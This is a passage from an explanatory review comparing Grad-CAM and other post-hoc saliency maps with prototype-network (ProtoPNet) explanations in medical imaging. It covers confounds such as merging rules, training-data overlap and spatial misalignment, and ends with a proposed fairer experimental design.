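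To check that the networks were comparable, the researchers measured how often the ordinary network and the ProtoPNet gave the same answer. With DenseNet-121, the two agreed on 97.5% of the test images. The ordinary network was right on 97.5% of images and the ProtoPNet on 98.1%, and two networks this accurate would agree on about 95.7% of images even if their errors were unrelated. High agreement on the label is therefore weak evidence that they based their answers on the same cells.

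The results also depended on which prototype supplied the reference map. The table gives average ranks among the eight methods for the ResNet-152 networks, where 1 would mean the closest match on every measure:

| Post-hoc map | Compared with prototype 1 | Compared with prototype 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Occlusion | 4.8 | 1.8 |
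| SmoothGrad | 5.0 | 3.0 |

For prototype 1, plain gradients came closest and SmoothGrad was second to last. For prototype 2, occlusion and SmoothGrad came closest. The ordinary network's maps were the same in both columns, so the change in ranking can't reflect a change in their faithfulness.

Overall, SmoothGrad and occlusion maps resembled the ProtoPNet maps most. Amorim and colleagues suggest this may be because ProtoPNet maps are smooth. Grad-CAM maps are smooth too, so they might have done well on this test for the same reason.

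### Training images

Differences in the training images can also make a comparison unfair. Qiu declined to compare localisation scores with CIPL, the prototype network for chest X-rays, because CIPL's localisation model was trained on 111,240 images from ChestX-ray14. These include 24,716 of the 25,596 images in the official test split.

The official test split has 25,596 images, 880 of them with expert boxes, which leaves exactly 24,716. CIPL's localisation model therefore trained on every test image except the ones with boxes, so it was not trained on the labels of the X-rays used for scoring. But the official split keeps all of a patient's X-rays together, so the model may have trained on other X-rays of the same patients. It also had 43% more training images than Qiu's classifiers. Either difference could raise its score, and it's not possible to tell from the published numbers by how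 much.

### Merging many maps into one

Grad-CAM gives one map per class, while a prototype network gives one per prototype. The prototype maps have to be merged before the two methods can be compared as pictures. Barnett and colleagues averaged the maps of the correct class, weighting each by its similarity score, and call the result a "dramatic simplification" of the full explanation.

The merging rule can change the score even when the network and the image stay the same. Suppose a map has three cells, and the lesion fills the first. One prototype has activations [1, 0, 0] and a weight of 3, and another has activations [0, 0, 1] and a weight of 1.

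| Merging rule | Merged map | Share of the map inside the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | [0.75, 0, 0.25] | 75% |
| Plain average | [0.5, 0, 0.5] | 50% |
| Maximum in each cell | [1, 0, 1] | 50% |
| Map with the largest weight only | [1, 0, 0] | 100% |

The choice of threshold also affects the score. Keeping only values above 0.5 raises the weighted average from 75% to 100% because it removes the cell outside the lesion.

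If the weights are the prototypes' contributions to the class score, the weighted average describes this network best, since three quarters of the combined contribution comes from the lesion cell. It is less exact on real images, because a prototype map usually has some value in every cell, but ProtoPNet's pooling uses only the best match. A more faithful merged map would place each prototype's contribution in the cell that produced it and leave the other cells at zero. The values would then add up to the part of the score that those prototypes contributed, much as a CAM map adds up to the logit.

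Merging only the prototypes of the correct class also leaves out those that lower its score, and there can be many of them. Pathak and colleagues studied several networks, including BRAIxProtoPNet++, a version of ProtoPNet that also learns from a second network that processes the whole mammogram. On a typical image, 200 of its prototypes contributed positively and 200 negatively.

Pathak and colleagues avoided merging by scoring separate patches, but their results depend heavily on how many patches they counted. Each patch was 130×130 pixels in an image of 1,536×768. They measured IoU with the expert's region for the strongest prototype, the strongest ten and all the active ones:

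| Network | Strongest prototype | Strongest ten | All active prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| BRAIxProtoPNet++ | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| PIP-Net | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

PIP-Net ranks first when the models are scored on one prototype, but last when they are scored on all of them. BRAIxProtoPNet++ moves from last to first, probably because it has 400 prototypes, while PIP-Net had about 90 on average. The scores rise steadily as prototypes are added, which suggests that only the best-fitting patch counts. If so, adding patches can't lower the score, even though a doctor who saw 400 of them wouldn't know which one to trust.

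The study's comparison with a non-prototype model has the same difficulty. GMIC, a breast cancer classifier that selects suspicious patches from its own saliency map, had an IoU of 0.05 with six patches. The prototype networks scored 0.10 to 0.13 with ten patches, and Pathak and colleagues conclude that these networks locate lesions better. But GMIC had fewer patches that could match a lesion, and with a single patch the prototype networks scored only 0.04 to 0.07. The study did not include Grad-CAM.

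### Whether the marked pixels caused the match

A prototype map may also highlight the wrong pixels, because each cell of its coarse grid depends on pixels well outside the square it appears to cover. Sacha, Jura and colleagues call this spatial misalignment in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023).

To measure it, they take the prototype that matches an image most strongly and draw a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. A search program then alters only the pixels outside the box, trying to weaken the match. If the box held all the evidence, nothing would happen. They record the relative fall in the prototype's highest similarity and how far the box moves, measured as 1 minus the IoU of the old and new boxes:

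| Network and images | Movement of the box | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-34, birds | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet with VGG16, birds | 17.9% | 7.0% | 71.0%, 64.9% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 35.3% | 28.4% | 88.1%, 78.1% |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-34 and extra training, birds | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5%, 74.0% |

The extra training shows the network each image twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, and penalises it if the prototype's map changes. It also hides random rectangles in some training images. The second pass lengthened training by about 40%, but accuracy on normal images stayed the same.

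These figures show that a map can fall inside an expert's outline while the match depends partly on pixels outside it. IAIA-BL's 0.94 could include such cases. The figures describe the worst changes the program could find in images of birds and cars, so they don't measure how often prototype maps are misleading on ordinary X-rays.

Grad-CAM maps are computed from the same sort of grid and have the same weakness, so misalignment is not a reason to prefer Grad-CAM. But the size of the problem varies with the network. Sacha and colleagues attribute VGG16's smaller changes to the smaller receptive field of each of its cells. Comparing a Grad-CAM map from one network design with a prototype map from another would therefore confound the effect of the network with the effect of the method.

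### Grad-CAM on the prototype network itself

The most direct way to separate the effect of the mapping method from that of the network is to make both kinds of map from the same prototype network. *ProtoMask* (2025), a paper on a newer prototype network, lists Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad as alternatives to enlarging the similarity grid. It also mentions layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to prototypes, which traces a match back to the pixels.

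Grad-CAM needs care here, because in a ProtoPNet the gradient points towards whatever the best-matching patch still lacks. Suppose the features have two channels and the prototype is (2, 1). Cell a has the features (2, 0.4) and cell b has (0, 1). With the similarity formula that ProtoPNet uses and a weight of 1, the results are:

| | Cell a | Cell b |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the prototype | 0.36 | 4 |
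| Similarity | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| HiResCAM | 0.98 | 0 |

Pooling keeps only the match in cell a, so a small change in cell b does not affect the score. Cell a has the right amount of the first feature but too little of the second, so the gradient is zero for the first channel and positive for the second. Grad-CAM therefore highlights cell b, where the second feature is strongest. HiResCAM avoids this error by multiplying gradient and feature within each cell.

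On the training image that supplied the prototype, the distance is zero, so the gradient is also zero and both methods would give a blank map despite the perfect match. A low Grad-CAM score on a ProtoPNet could therefore be an artifact of using Grad-CAM with that model, and researchers should report HiResCAM or an occlusion map alongside it.

*ProtoCAM* (Ebadi, 2026) runs Grad-CAM on a prototype network for breast ultrasound. The network's prototypes are averages over whole lesions instead of learned parts. Ebadi presents heatmaps for one benign, one malignant and one normal image as confirmation that the model focuses on lesions.

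The network has little choice but to focus on the lesion, because it averages the feature maps only over cells inside the expert's lesion mask, for new images as well as in training. The heatmaps therefore can't confirm that the network would find the lesion without the mask. The masks may also make classification easier, since a normal image has no lesion to outline and a blank mask would reveal that the image is normal.

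### A fairer comparison

None of these studies avoids all the problems, but their weaknesses together suggest a better design. The design described next is an inference, and no one has tested it.

Researchers would train an ordinary network and a prototype network with the same convolutional layers, patient split, image size and rule for choosing the final version. They would repeat the training with several random seeds. Each test image would then have four maps:

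- Grad-CAM on the ordinary network
- Grad-CAM on the prototype network
- HiResCAM on the prototype network
- the prototype network's own map, merged by a rule fixed in advance

Researchers would score the same share of pixels from every map, such as the top 5%, on whole images. Position controls would show what a region of that size scores by chance. They would also make an occlusion map for each network, using the same grid, and compare each heatmap with its own network's occlusion map.

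They would also hide the expert's region and a random region of equal size in the images given to both networks. This would show whether one network relies on the lesion more than the other, without using any heatmap.

The experiment should run twice, once with no expert masks in training and once with both networks trained on the same masks, with separate masks kept for scoring. If a prototype network scored higher only when it alone was trained on masks, its advantage would come from the annotations.

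The other results would separate the map from the network:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The prototype network's own map and its HiResCAM map both beat Grad-CAM on the ordinary network, and hiding the lesion affects the prototype network more | Prototype training made the network rely more on the lesion |
| On the prototype network, its own map beats Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on both masks and occlusion | The prototype map is the better map of that network |
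| On the prototype network, its own map wins on masks but not on occlusion | The prototype map looks more sensible but doesn't describe the network better |
| No map clearly beats the position controls | The masks can't rank the methods on these images |

Even this design would test only which regions the maps highlight. A prototype network also shows the reader a training patch that it presents as similar, which Grad-CAM does not do. Pathak and colleagues separately checked whether a prototype's ten best matches showed the same kind of abnormality. For prototypes that matched lesions, the average share of matches showing the most common type, either a mass or a calcification, was between 22% and 37%. A prototype network could therefore score higher than Grad-CAM on the masks and still show doctors patches that have little in common.
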